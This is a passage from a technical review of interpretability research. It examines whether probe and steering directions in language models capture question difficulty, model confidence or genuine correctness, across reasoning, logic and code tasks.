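Lugoloobi and Russell steered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B along their difficulty direction while it solved problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. Steering towards "easy" raised its accuracy at every level of predicted difficulty, shortened its answers and led it to write more code. In their main example, the unsteered model repeated a fragment of a word until it reached its length limit. Steering may therefore have prevented this kind of failure rather than changed the model's estimate of difficulty. The experiment would need a control that steers along a random direction of the same length to distinguish these explanations.

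In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) steered R1-Distill-Qwen-7B along a difficulty direction while it reasoned about programming problems, using eight strengths from strongly "easy" to strongly "hard". The model's reasoning stayed between about 38,000 and 41,000 tokens long. As controls, they also steered it along a random direction and one perpendicular to the difficulty direction, with much the same results.

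Gjølbye and colleagues also studied how the activations moved during reasoning. They defined directness as the distance between the first and last activations divided by the length of the path between them. After adjusting for the number of tokens, they found that reasoning models followed more direct paths on harder programming problems. They then erased difficulty from the recorded activations by removing one direction at a time until a linear probe could barely predict it. This took three rounds for programming and six for mathematics, and it changed the correlation between difficulty and directness by less than 0.001. They conclude that the difficulty information a probe can read does not contribute to the more direct paths. The erasure is weak evidence for this, because removing a few directions from a 3,584-dimensional space hardly changes the distances in it. The steering test is more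 informative, but it covered only one model.

In *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 497 olympiad problems to predict how many tokens a model would write. Features of the text, such as its length, explained about half the variation in the probes' predictions. When the researchers shifted Qwen3.5-4B's activations for the prompt along the difficulty direction, the readings in later layers changed as expected, but the length of the reasoning did not. They tested only one layer and one strength, so a larger change might have had an effect.

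Both more recent studies suggest that a direction can track difficulty closely without controlling how long the model works. They also found that difficulty was spread over several directions, so subtracting a single difficulty direction from an outcome contrast would leave some of the difficulty signal behind. Comparing attempts at the same question avoids this problem because it doesn't require knowing how the model represents difficulty.

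### An early signal that vanishes within questions

Bulut used this comparison to re-examine an earlier finding that a probe can predict a solution's success from its first four tokens. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B generated 256 solutions to each of 128 MATH problems. Across problems, a rebuilt probe reached an AUROC of 0.849, close to the 0.84 in the original study. Bulut then applied the same probe within each of the 22 problems that had enough correct and incorrect solutions. Its AUROC fell to 0.496, with a 95% interval from 0.466 to 0.527. It was indistinguishable from chance at all ten points Bulut checked, up to 512 tokens into the solution.

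The score across problems also fell, to 0.586 by the sixteenth token and to about 0.55 from the thirty-second. The probe read only the most recent tokens, and at the start it was probably detecting information about the prompt there, which faded as the model wrote more.

A probe trained across problems learns mainly to recognise hard ones, so it could miss a weaker signal about the individual attempt. To check this, Bulut subtracted each problem's average activation and trained a new probe on the remainder. It scored 0.490 after four tokens, 0.556 after 32 and between 0.52 and 0.54 after that. Separate probes for each problem found a strong signal in only three of the 22, with AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.92. Those three problems accounted for 84 of the 2,178 failures. In two of them, the incorrect solutions were four to six times shorter than the correct ones, because the model had sometimes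 answered without reasoning.

Question difficulty explained nearly all of the early signal for this model on these problems. The test doesn't cover what activations contain later, when the model has had more chances to use an idea or make a mistake.

### Kirin's test before the answer

Kirin's study of Ouro-RLTT is the most thorough effort to separate a question's difficulty from the course of a particular attempt at it. The 2.6-billion-parameter model is looped, meaning that it runs the same layers repeatedly for each token, in this case four times. The main task is a set of synthetic logic questions. One states that it is not raining and that it rains if the valve is not closed, then asks whether "the valve is closed" is true, false or unknown. A program computes the correct answer, and Kirin sampled four attempts at each question.

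In an earlier version of the study, the probe read everything before the line that gives the final answer. By then, 56% of the attempts that gave a usable answer had stated the correct conclusion, so the probe may only have been detecting whether a stated answer was correct. For the new version, Kirin cut every attempt after 48 tokens and excluded those that had already stated an answer. Of the cuts tried, 48 tokens was the longest at which at least three quarters of the training attempts hadn't yet stated an answer, so the choice didn't depend on which attempts were correct. The probe then read the average activation over the prompt and these 48 tokens.

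On 599 new questions, the probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758. Token confidence, based on the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it sampled, reached only 0.515. But two measures of difficulty, the number of steps needed for the proof and the length of the prompt, were enough to reach 0.686. The probe's advantage over token confidence is therefore not strong evidence that the activations reveal how the reasoning is going.

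Kirin noticed this after seeing the result, so planned a second test in advance, with 1,164 more questions that all needed proofs of three or four steps. The baseline now included six facts about each question: prompt length, proof length, the numbers of variables, facts and rules, and which option was correct.

| Questions | Baseline | AUROC of baseline | AUROC of activations | Gain from activations (95% interval) |
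|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | Token confidence | 0.515 | 0.758 | 0.243 (0.129 to 0.365) |
| Second set | Token confidence | 0.530 | 0.683 | 0.153 (0.047 to 0.259) |
| Second set | Token confidence and question features | 0.681 | 0.683 | 0.053 (−0.006 to 0.109) |

On the second set, adding the question features cut the gain from 0.153 to 0.053, and the interval now included zero. Whether it included zero depended on how Kirin's software happened to break ties when dividing the questions into groups for training. Across 31 random ways of breaking ties, the interval excluded zero in 16. The test included only 59 incorrect answers, too few to settle whether a small gain is real.

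The baseline had to include the correct option because the activations contain information about it. Kirin trained a probe on the first set to predict which option an attempt would choose, then applied it to wrong attempts. The probe picked the correct option 70% of the time and the option the model actually chose 17% of the time. At this stage, the activations seem to contain more information about the correct answer than about the answer the model will choose. For example, if the model does better when the answer is "true" than when it is "unknown", this information will help predict success without reflecting anything about the attempt.

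Comparing attempts at the same question holds all of these features constant, so difficulty can't explain the results. The prompt's contribution also cancels, because each attempt adds exactly 48 tokens of its own. In 73 pairs from questions that Kirin had kept out of training, the probe scored the correct attempt higher 74% of the time, with an interval from 64% to 83%. Token confidence and the question features did so 52% of the time. When Kirin used all 237 pairs in the second set, always scoring them with a probe trained on other questions, the probe's figure was 71%. On the first set it was 68%.

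### What the within-question signal consists of

The signal is also present in the text. Kirin trained a simple text classifier, which counts words and short strings of characters, on the prompt and the same 48 tokens. It ranked the correct attempt higher in 75% of the 73 pairs and in 76% of all 237, at least as often as the probe. DeBERTa, a language model that Kirin trained further for this task, reached 72% on the 73 pairs. A direction found from these activations might therefore reflect a pattern of wording. On all pairs in the first set, the probe did better than the text classifiers, but that comparison was exploratory.

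The timing of the final answer explains much of what the probe and the text classifier detect. In 185 of the 237 pairs (78%), the incorrect attempt stated its final answer earlier than the correct one. The probe ranked 76% of these pairs correctly, but only 52% of the remaining 52 pairs. Nearly all the attempts stated their answers after the 48 tokens, so the probe wasn't reading the answers. Kirin suggests it picked up signs that the model was quickly approaching a wrong answer.

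Timing is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If the probe simply gave the higher score to whichever attempt would take longer to answer 76% of the time, it should have ranked only about 24% of the other 52 pairs correctly. It ranked 52% of them correctly, which suggests that it can separate some hasty wrong attempts from hasty right ones, although the number of pairs is small. Kirin also left out the roughly 30% of attempts that never gave a usable answer, often because they ran out of tokens. Failures that develop slowly are therefore probably under-represented, which could make haste look more important than it is.

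Kirin didn't find the same signal in mathematics. On 2,000 GSM8K problems, a probe that read the first 96 tokens ranked the correct attempt higher in 53% of 253 pairs, with an interval from 45% to 61%. This doesn't establish a signal or rule out a modest one. Correct and incorrect attempts differed little in when they stated their answers, which fits the idea that the logic result depended on timing. The mathematics result also agrees with Bulut, who found very little signal within mathematics problems. A test on a closely related model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, was inconclusive as well. The probe ranked 57% of 102 pairs correctly, but it could read only 32 tokens, and in most of the attempts Kirin inspected, the model had used those tokens to add invented options to the list of answers.

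An earlier GSM8K experiment by Kirin had a more basic problem. It allowed only 224 tokens per attempt. When Kirin repeated the procedure on 600 other problems, it counted 60.6% of the answers as correct. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that the software could read were correct. Of the 2,400 attempts, the original procedure had marked 747 correct ones as wrong, roughly four fifths of all those it marked wrong. Comparing attempts at the same question would not have corrected these labels.

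Kirin also tried to use this information, without success. Steering the model along the difference between the average activations of successful and unsuccessful attempts didn't consistently improve its answers, and neither did steering along directions chosen in six other ways. However, these directions came from older data rather than the 48-token test, and the evaluations were small. In another experiment, Kirin used a probe to choose which questions got more loops through the layers. More loops helped the model, but giving them to questions the probe marked as hard worked no better than giving them to random questions. The evaluation had 50 questions, so it could have detected only a large benefit.

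### What fixing the question removes and leaves

Comparing correct and incorrect attempts at the same question controls for difficulty as well as other features of the question. In Kirin's data, these included which answer was right, a feature that would be easy to overlook when listing what to control for. But most of the data went unused, because only 130 of the 1,164 logic questions and 93 of the 2,000 GSM8K problems had both a correct and an incorrect attempt.

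Haste and word choice remained possible explanations in the logic data. A model may also have lower confidence in failed attempts, and a probe could detect that without detecting any concept that would have helped.

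## Model confidence as a rival explanation

A successful attempt may differ from a failed one in several ways at once. Besides being right, the model may have high confidence in its answer, have settled on that answer, or have used a concept that made it right. Contrasting correct and incorrect attempts could yield a direction for any of these properties. The four attempts at the counting problem show how these properties can occur separately, once we add how each attempt ends.

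| Attempt | Right | Expects to be right | Has settled | Uses inclusion–exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound inclusion–exclusion: reaches 40 and stops | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Last digits: reaches 40, doubts it and starts rechecking | Yes | No | No | No |
| Forgotten overlap: reaches 31 and stops | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Subtraction slip: reaches 41, doubts it but gives up checking | No | No | Yes | Yes |

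No two columns match, so a researcher with enough attempts of all four kinds could distinguish the directions. But in most data, models are more confident when they are right, and the properties tend to occur together.

### Why confidence survives pairing

Comparing attempts at the same question controls for difficulty, but the model's confidence can still differ between attempts. In the earlier example, a useful idea occurred in 60% of correct attempts and 40% of incorrect ones, a difference of 0.2. Suppose confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, averages 0.7 in the correct attempts and 0.4 in the incorrect ones. If the directions for the idea and for confidence are perpendicular and equally long, the within-question contrast is 56 degrees from the idea direction and 34 degrees from the confidence direction. Comparing branches from a shared prefix has the same problem, because confidence can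 change as soon as they split.

Subtracting confidence could also remove part of the concept's signal. A model may be confident because it has corrected for the overlap, and then some of the confidence signal comes from the concept.

The same doubt applies to AlphaZero, whose value estimate is much like confidence in an answer. Because Schut and colleagues discarded near-ties, the two sides of most remaining pairs differ in value estimate. If any direction in a layer tracks that estimate, it will satisfy the inequalities for most pairs, whatever ideas the positions contain. The supposed concept would then be little more than the network's estimate of how well the game is going.

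AlphaZero's labels are worse than a verifier's for separating confidence from correctness. A verifier can mark a confident answer wrong, but AlphaZero's labels come from the search itself, so they provide almost no cases where the two differ. The teachability test gives some evidence against a pure value direction. Such a direction would have prototypes from all kinds of positions, and a student should learn little more from them than from random positions. Students did learn faster from the prototypes, but their play on random positions improved too, so the test doesn't rule out a direction that mixes a concept with value.

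### Confident wrong answers and hesitant right ones

The most informative comparison is between confident wrong answers and hesitant right ones. A direction for correctness should score the hesitant right answers higher, while a direction for confidence should score them lower. If a direction contains both, its AUROC on these cases shows which has more influence. An ordinary test of correct against incorrect attempts can't show this, because both components usually raise the AUROC.

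Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, came close to this comparison. Eight models answered questions and rated their confidence. Separately, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or abstain by saying "I don't know". The models had no information about this later choice when they rated their confidence. Sorting the answers by choice and correctness gives four groups, including wrong answers that a model chose to give and right ones that it withheld.

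Kumaran trained linear probes on the activations of Google's Gemma 4 31B for 2,000 multiple-choice trivia questions. The activations came from before the model received the instructions about abstaining. The table gives the highest AUROC at any layer.

| What the probe predicts | At the end of the question | Just after the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer is correct | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Whether the model will stand by it | 0.68 | 0.94 |

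The activations after the answer thus contained far more information about the later decision than about correctness. The decision often did not match whether the answer was correct. Gemma 4 abstained on only 15.3% of questions but answered at least 35% wrongly, so it must have kept wrong answers to about a fifth of all the questions. The probe for correctness did no better than a combination of the model's stated confidence and its token probabilities, which also reached about 0.66.

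The weights of the two probes were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of −0.01 (1 means that two directions are the same and 0 that they are perpendicular). This is weaker evidence against the confidence explanation than it may seem, because two unrelated or noisy directions are usually close to perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions. A probe's weights can also leave out a property that a difference of means would include, as the example with unusual notation showed. The models abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones, by 3 to 26 percentage points depending on the model and the questions. The difference of means between right and wrong answers would therefore include some of the difference between standing by an answer and abstaining.

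Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, compared accuracy and confidence directions using both probes and differences of means. They studied models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from three families. In Qwen2.5-7B, a probe for accuracy and a probe for stated confidence had a cosine similarity below 0.04 at every layer. With differences of means, the similarity between the two directions was as high as +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, and as low as −0.63 when it solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same response. The prompt can therefore affect how strongly an accuracy contrast is related to confidence, and even whether the relationship is positive or negative.

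Miao and Ungar trained their accuracy probe to predict how often the model answered each question correctly in 50 samples, so the probe may have learned question difficulty. Their results separate the model's stated confidence from its expected success, but they don't show what distinguishes a correct answer from an incorrect one to the same question.

"Confidence" also covers more than one signal. In Kumaran's experiments on models that answered without reasoning first, token probabilities predicted correctness and the decision to abstain about equally well. Stated confidence predicted the decision better, by a median of 0.13 in AUROC. After Kumaran removed what stated confidence shared with token probabilities, the remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness at about chance (0.49). A researcher who controls only for token probabilities could therefore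 leave a strong confidence signal in the contrast. This risk is greater with models that reason at length, because their uncertainty is spread over the whole reasoning trace and the probability of the final answer token reflects little of it.

A correctness probe's score can also rise because the model has settled on an answer. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) trained a probe to predict whether Qwen2.5-7B's first answers to trivia questions were correct. Tran then kept the probe fixed while a user asked the model to answer again and not to change its answer unless it was sure it had been wrong. For answers that were wrong both times, the probe's estimated chance of being correct rose by an average of 0.32 on questions held out of its training. In a version that included the training questions, the estimate rose by 0.40 for the 67 wrong answers that the model repeated word for word, even though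 they were still wrong. Llama-3-8B showed a smaller rise of 0.20, but the effect wasn't consistent in the other four models. If the effect occurs during reasoning, it could help explain why the 8B probe of Subhnil and colleagues missed so many failures past the point of no return.

Common misconceptions provide evidence against the confidence explanation, because a model may be confident about them and wrong. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models a correct and an incorrect answer to each question in TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that many people answer incorrectly. Probes trained on the activations at the last token distinguished correct from incorrect answers with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97. Difficulty can't explain this result, because each question came with both kinds of answer. Neither can the forms of confidence visible in the output, because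 the probes did far better on these questions than output-based measures such as the probability a model gives to an answer being true.

On standard questions, however, the probes only matched the output measures. Probes trained on one set of questions did poorly on others, with AUROCs from 0.39 to 0.66, although training on several sets raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91 for most models. Cho and colleagues supplied the answers, so the models were judging statements instead of solving problems. The study is evidence for a signal for truth beyond output confidence, but it doesn't show that correct solutions to a mathematical problem differ in that signal.

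### Steering confidence

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's confidence affects what it does, which makes confidence harder to ignore as a by-product of solving a problem. The researchers gave GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice trivia questions, then gave it the same questions again with an option to abstain. They measured each question's difficulty by running it 20 times with the options in different orders and recording the share of correct answers. They then predicted abstention from this difficulty and from the model's confidence in its original answer, based on its token probabilities.

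Confidence alone predicted when GPT-4o abstained better than difficulty alone did, with a pseudo-R² of 0.106 compared with 0.019. A pseudo-R² of 0 means the predictions are no better than always guessing the average rate. When the researchers used both, the effect of difficulty was small and no longer statistically significant. Confidence therefore captures something that difficulty does not, although neither explains most of the variation in when GPT-4o abstained.

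They tested causation by steering Gemma 3 27B with a direction built from 50 correct answers. In 25 of them, the model strongly preferred its chosen option to abstaining, and in the other 25 the preference was weak. Correctness therefore stayed fixed while confidence varied, which is the reverse of an outcome contrast.

| Steering | Abstained | Answered correctly | Answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
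| Strongest towards low confidence | 66.5% | 20% | 14% |
| Strongest towards high confidence | 7.0% | 50% | 43% |

The last two columns follow from the reported accuracy on the questions the model answered, which fell from 59.2% to 53.7%. Steering towards high confidence added almost as many wrong answers as right ones. Someone who counted only the extra correct answers might mistake this for an improvement in knowledge.

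The experiment provides weaker evidence about how the steering works. Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in probability from abstaining to the real answers, or 71% when they control for difficulty. But the model chooses among the options according to those same probabilities, so its choices couldn't have changed without some shift. The direction may also partly represent the abstention option itself, because the researchers used the probability of that option to select the 50 answers. They didn't steer along a direction built from correct and incorrect answers, so the study doesn't directly compare the two explanations.

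Reasoning models allow a finer distinction between correctness and confidence. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* covers three 32-billion-parameter models on mathematics, science and general knowledge. In 84% to 89% of solutions, the model proposed only one distinct answer, and it proposed that answer about five to nine times on average before stopping. The answer's correctness stays the same in these solutions while the model moves from rechecking the answer to committing to it.

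After each proposal, the researchers added a sentence that prompted the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They computed a latent confidence direction by subtracting the average activation for low ratings from the average for high ratings, and a commitment direction by subtracting the average activation at earlier proposals from the average at final ones. The two directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.028 in the layers compared. Steering along the confidence direction changed both the stated confidence and the chance that the model would backtrack, or go back over its work. Steering along the commitment direction changed backtracking about as much but had little effect on stated confidence. Expecting to be right and having settled on an answer therefore seem to be at least partly separate in these models.

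In two of the three models, the confidence direction also tracked commitment to wrong answers. Among incorrect solutions, activations further along this direction were more likely to come from a final proposal, with rank correlations of 0.36 and 0.58. In the third model, the direction did not correlate with commitment across all solutions.

The researchers then added a small amount of the confidence direction at every token from the start of a solution.

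| Model | Change in length | Average change in accuracy | Accuracy on AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | −15.2% | −2.3 points | 80.8% to 75.8% |
| Qwen 3 32B | −8.4% | −0.4 points | 71.7% to 70.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | −20.0% | −1.2 points | 63.3% to 60.8% |

Solutions became shorter, and accuracy tended to fall on the harder questions. The researchers suggest that extra confidence early on makes a model commit to steps it should have reconsidered. The AIME figures are consistent with four attempts at each of 30 problems, so Olmo's five-point fall would be six attempts out of 120. Waiting 5,000 tokens before steering brought Olmo's accuracy back to 79.2% but lowered the distilled model's further, to 58.3%. This suggests that much of the variation in these results is due to chance.

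The effect on length is easier to establish, and it matters for concept discovery because a direction that contains confidence can make a model's reasoning shorter and more decisive without adding any idea that helps solve the problem. The study has no correctness direction for comparison, so it doesn't show how much latent confidence an outcome contrast would capture.

### Detecting a particular error

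Activations can also contain information about a specific mistake. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, gave models multi-step arithmetic problems and replaced the result of an earlier step with a wrong one. Some wrong results were off by one, some were ten times too large, and others came from the wrong operation or unit. Linear probes distinguished the corrupted versions from the originals with AUROCs above 0.98 in all four models, and did so again when one of the models ran in reasoning mode. The probes still scored above 0.91 on a kind of error that was absent from their training. Six measures based on token probabilities all scored 0.70 or lower.

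The same probes didn't predict whether the corruption would spoil the final answer, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.53. The four models in standard mode also never hedged. When Goel and colleagues asked for confidence scores, the scores clustered at the two extremes, with similar error rates at both. A model can evidently represent that something is wrong without becoming less confident or avoiding the error.

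The probes' failure to predict outcomes is weaker evidence than their success at detecting corruption. Goel and colleagues trained the probes to recognise corruption, and a probe trained on outcomes might have done better. They counted an outcome as a failure only if the model got the problem right without the corruption and wrong with it. In standard mode, the models solved 23% to 31% of the uncorrupted problems. Judging by the number of traces, there were about 86 problems per model, so at most about 27 could have met this definition. According to the printed formula, the comparison group also included problems that the model got wrong both times, which makes a score near 0.5 hard to interpret.

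*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) provides better evidence that a probe can check a particular result. The researchers gave Gemma 2 2B three-digit sums such as 327 + 471 and read its activations at the equals sign, just before the answer. One probe predicted the first digit of the model's answer, and another predicted the first digit of the correct answer. In late layers, the better types of probe were right more than 90% of the time on both tasks.

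By design, the model was wrong on half of these sums. A probe that could read only the digit the model was about to write would have matched the true digit about half the time. To check whether the probe was doing the addition itself, Sun and colleagues tested an early layer. The two numbers were already easy to read there, but the true sum became readable only in later layers. The model therefore seems to compute at least partial information about the correct result, even when it writes a different digit.

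Sun and colleagues predicted an error whenever the two probes disagreed. This method and most of the others they tried were right more than 90% of the time. On worked solutions to addition problems from GSM8K, error detectors reached 80% to 90% accuracy in late layers, and detectors trained only on bare sums reached about 85%. A general confidence signal doesn't identify the correct digit, so these probes must read something more specific. Uncertainty could still contribute to the error detection, because the probes may be more likely to disagree when the model gives two digits similar probabilities. A comparison with token probabilities would help to settle this, but the main experiments don't include one.

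An outcome contrast could miss this information completely. Suppose a sum begins with 4 or 5 equally often, and an activation has one entry for the digit the model will write and one for the true digit. Correct answers have activations of (4, 4) or (5, 5), and wrong answers have (4, 5) or (5, 4). Both groups average (4.5, 4.5), so the difference of means is zero, even though comparing the two entries would identify every error. Unless some direction in the activations also encodes whether the digits match, a researcher who subtracts averages may find confidence and miss the more specific signal.

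It is also unclear how far the method extends. Sun and colleagues report similar results for Phi-3 and for subtraction, but the main experiments cover only one small model, addition and a single digit. Every step in the worked solutions was a short equation, so the probes had a fixed position to read from and one correct digit to predict. Most steps in a proof or a program offer neither. In the counting problem, a perfect arithmetic check would flag the attempt that uses inclusion–exclusion but contains a subtraction error, and pass the one that ignores the overlap, because 99 − 49 − 19 is 31. Correct arithmetic contributes to a right answer, but checking it doesn't show whether the model used the concept.

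There is some evidence from logic that activations can contain specific results beyond arithmetic. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a model with 0.6 billion parameters answered "yes" to all 1,200 questions about whether an argument was valid, although the correct answer was "no" for half of them. A probe on its activations still separated valid from invalid arguments with an AUROC of 0.964, on logical structures absent from the probe's training data. The probe couldn't have been detecting the model's answer, because that never varied. But validity is a property of the question, so this signal would cancel out in a within-question contrast.

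## Passing and failing programs

Two written solutions to a mathematical problem usually differ in many places, and comparing their answers doesn't show which difference made one of them wrong. With code, a researcher can make a single change to a working program and run the tests again. A program for the counting problem might return

n − (n//2 + n//5 − n//10)

where // means division without the remainder. For n = 99, this is 99 − (49 + 19 − 9) = 40. If the researcher deletes the last term, the program returns 31 and fails. Everything else is the same, so the missing correction for the overlap must be the cause. The researcher can also make the opposite kind of change, such as renaming a variable, and use the tests to check that the program still behaves as before. Both are harder in prose, because a model can write a false sentence and correct it later, and a paraphrase may change the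 meaning.

A single edit can make a program fail without changing the concept being studied. For example, replacing the first n with n − 1 makes the program return 39, which also fails, but the program still applies inclusion–exclusion correctly.

### Reference solutions and failed attempts

In *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025) paired the benchmark's reference solution for each task with a program that had failed the tests, instead of using controlled edits. The tasks came from HumanEval, a set of short self-contained problems, and BigCodeBench, whose tasks call outside software libraries. The researchers studied four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

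They showed a model the task and one of the two programs, without mentioning correctness, and read the activation at the last token. For each layer, they subtracted the activations in each pair, centred the differences and took the first principal component. As explained earlier, centring can remove the difference the pairs share unless the order of subtraction is random for each pair. They used a separate set of pairs to choose the layer.

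Each new task in the test came with a reference program and three failed attempts. The researchers counted how often the reference scored highest along the direction. They compared this with the likelihood the model gave to each program, averaged over its tokens, and with two forms of stated confidence. The table shows the better of the two forms. Random guessing would pick the reference 25% of the time.

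| Model | BigCodeBench: likelihood | Stated confidence | Direction | HumanEval: likelihood | Stated confidence | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 5.7% | 28.9% | 51.1% | 21.3% | 40.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 5.0% | 41.1% | 54.4% | 36.8% | 7.0% | 60.7% |
| CodeLlama | 4.8% | 24.7% | 50.3% | 21.3% | 28.9% | 41.4% |
| OpenCoder | 6.4% | 27.3% | 56.3% | 36.5% | 31.0% | 44.0% |

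The direction did better than both alternatives for every model. But the correct program was always the benchmark's reference solution, and the failed attempts always came from other language models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B on BigCodeBench. The programs therefore differed in authorship and style as well as correctness, both when the researchers built the direction and when they tested it. A direction that tracked only the style of the reference solutions would have had a perfect score.

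Based on the likelihoods the models assign, the difference in style seems large. On BigCodeBench, the reference was the most likely of the four programs only about 5% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The reference solutions are evidently unusual to the models compared with code from other language models, which could make them easier to identify using a direction.

### Ranking a model's own programs

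A second experiment removed the difference in authorship by comparing programs written by the same model. Each model wrote ten programs per task, and Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues used the direction to rank them. The table gives the share of tasks for which the top-ranked program passed, averaged over the four models. The rates on BigCodeBench are low because three stronger models had all failed the tasks used.

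| How the top program was chosen | HumanEval | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 53.7% | 4.6% |
| By likelihood | 57.5% | 4.4% |
| Direction from the same benchmark | 56.4% | 3.5% |
| Direction from MBPP+, an easier benchmark | 41.1% | 5.2% |
| Direction from 20 synthetic tasks | 59.5% | 5.5% |

So the direction that had picked out the reference in half of the BigCodeBench tasks did no better than chance at picking out working programs when the model had written all of them. The researchers report larger gains, with their best ranking raising the success rate over a single attempt by an average of 21.3% on HumanEval and 51.1% on BigCodeBench. These averages seem to count success anywhere among the first few programs in the ranking, because a random order also gained 32.5% on BigCodeBench. For three of the four models, none of their directions beat a single attempt on BigCodeBench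 when only the top program counted.

Llama 3.2 11B wrote both the correct and the incorrect program for each synthetic task, so the programs in a pair do not differ in authorship. On BigCodeBench, the direction from these pairs found the reference in only 12% to 33% of tasks. Yet it ranked the models' own programs better than the direction from the benchmark's pairs did, with about 81 successes in 1,468 choices compared with 51. We would expect this reversal if the direction from the benchmark's pairs partly represented authorship. The evidence is only suggestive, since the ranking experiment used a single split of the data and few of its comparisons were statistically significant.

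In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) applied the same method to passing and failing programs written by the same model. They used Qwen3-Coder-30B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, with ten programs per problem. The directions had pooled AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.77 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems, and 0.59 and 0.61 on BigCodeBench.

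Campos and colleagues also built directions and other predictors from programs in one language and tested them on another, using Python, C++ and Java. Pooled AUROCs ranged from 0.67 to 0.81, but AUROCs within problems ranged only from 0.58 to 0.64, so much of the apparent success came from recognising problems that the model tends to fail. For Qwen3-Coder, the best predictor within problems was the model's own probability of answering "Yes" when asked whether the program was correct. When the language stayed the same, the trained predictors reached 0.69 to 0.78 within problems for gpt-oss. Its activations therefore contain information about individual programs, but what the predictors learned didn't transfer to a new language.

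Confidence is also a strong baseline for predicting correctness in models that refine a whole text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) reports that probes could detect correctness in six such models for code, but did not consistently outperform confidence. Steering the models along the probes' directions did not reliably improve results.

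### Changing how the direction is built

In their 2026 follow-up, Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether the original result depended on how the direction was built. They tried 576 configurations across the same four models and two benchmarks, varying the method (the mean difference or the first principal component), where they read the activations (the last token or an average over the program), the prompts (six combinations) and the source of pairs (three options).

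The mean difference generally beat the principal component on both benchmarks, but the best place to read the activations depended on the benchmark. With the mean difference and a neutral prompt, averaging the activations over the program gave 71% to 77% accuracy on BigCodeBench, compared with 48% to 54% for the last token. On HumanEval, the last token gave 65% to 75% and the average gave 50% to 64%.

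An accuracy of 77% is much higher than any in the first study, but the test still used the direction to distinguish the reference from other models' failed attempts. An average over the whole program also contains more of the program's style than the last token does. The improvement may therefore come as much from style as from correctness.

The source of the pairs mattered most on BigCodeBench, where it explained 75% of the variation in accuracy. Directions built from BigCodeBench's own pairs averaged 52%. The average fell to 35% with pairs from MBPP+ and to 22% with synthetic pairs, slightly worse than guessing. On HumanEval, the corresponding averages were 50%, 43% and 42%. If the models had one dominant direction for correctness, the choice of pairs should have mattered less.

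### Pairs that differ only in the fault

Ribeiro and colleagues suspected that incidental differences between programs were weakening the direction, so they built new pairs by inserting a single fault into each reference solution, a technique software engineers call mutation. Their 20 mutation operators included replacing + with −, changing a constant, deleting a statement, replacing "and" with "or" and returning nothing instead of a value. The software checked types first to avoid faults that would cause a trivial crash, such as subtracting one piece of text from another.

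They kept only mutants that failed the tests, which left 27,928 for BigCodeBench and 4,566 for HumanEval. To vary how the code looked as well, they had a larger Qwen model rewrite the mutants in ways that preserved their behaviour, such as renaming variables. They kept a rewrite only if it failed in the same way as the original mutant. This added 9,585 programs for BigCodeBench and 1,262 for HumanEval.

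The table shows results, averaged over the other choices, for directions built from these pairs with the mean difference. The "new pairs" are mutation pairs from tasks that were not used to build the direction. The "real candidates" are the reference and three failed attempts, as before.

| Benchmark | Pairs used to build the direction | Accuracy on new pairs | Accuracy on real candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
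| BigCodeBench | Reference and failed attempt | – | 56.7% |
| BigCodeBench | Reference and mutant | 83.3% | 19.6% |
| BigCodeBench | Mutants and rewrites | 81.7% | 19.0% |
| HumanEval | Reference and failed attempt | – | 52.8% |
| HumanEval | Reference and mutant | 71.6% | 47.6% |
| HumanEval | Mutants and rewrites | 71.1% | 48.5% |

Isolating the fault did not help on either benchmark. On BigCodeBench, the direction separated solutions from their mutants on new tasks, so it captured a consistent difference between them, but it did worse than guessing on real candidates. Part of the problem was the choice of layer. When Ribeiro and colleagues chose the layer using real candidates instead of mutants, accuracy rose from 19.6% to 32.9%, still far below 56.7%.

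They attribute the failure to the fact that a mutant is a damaged copy of the solution, while a real failed attempt may use a different algorithm and structure. The mutants may also be unlike the mistakes that models make, since the operators checked only whether an edit was valid, not whether it was plausible.

The direction might also detect code that looks out of place. A mutation can make a natural program slightly odd, for instance by turning a condition into "if True". Among the real candidates on BigCodeBench, the odd program is usually the reference, judging by the likelihoods in the first study. A direction that detects oddness would therefore give the reference a low score, which fits an accuracy below 25%. The mutation direction did much better on HumanEval, where the reference was the most likely program about as often as expected by chance, or somewhat more often. Comparing each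 program's score along the direction with its likelihood would test this explanation.

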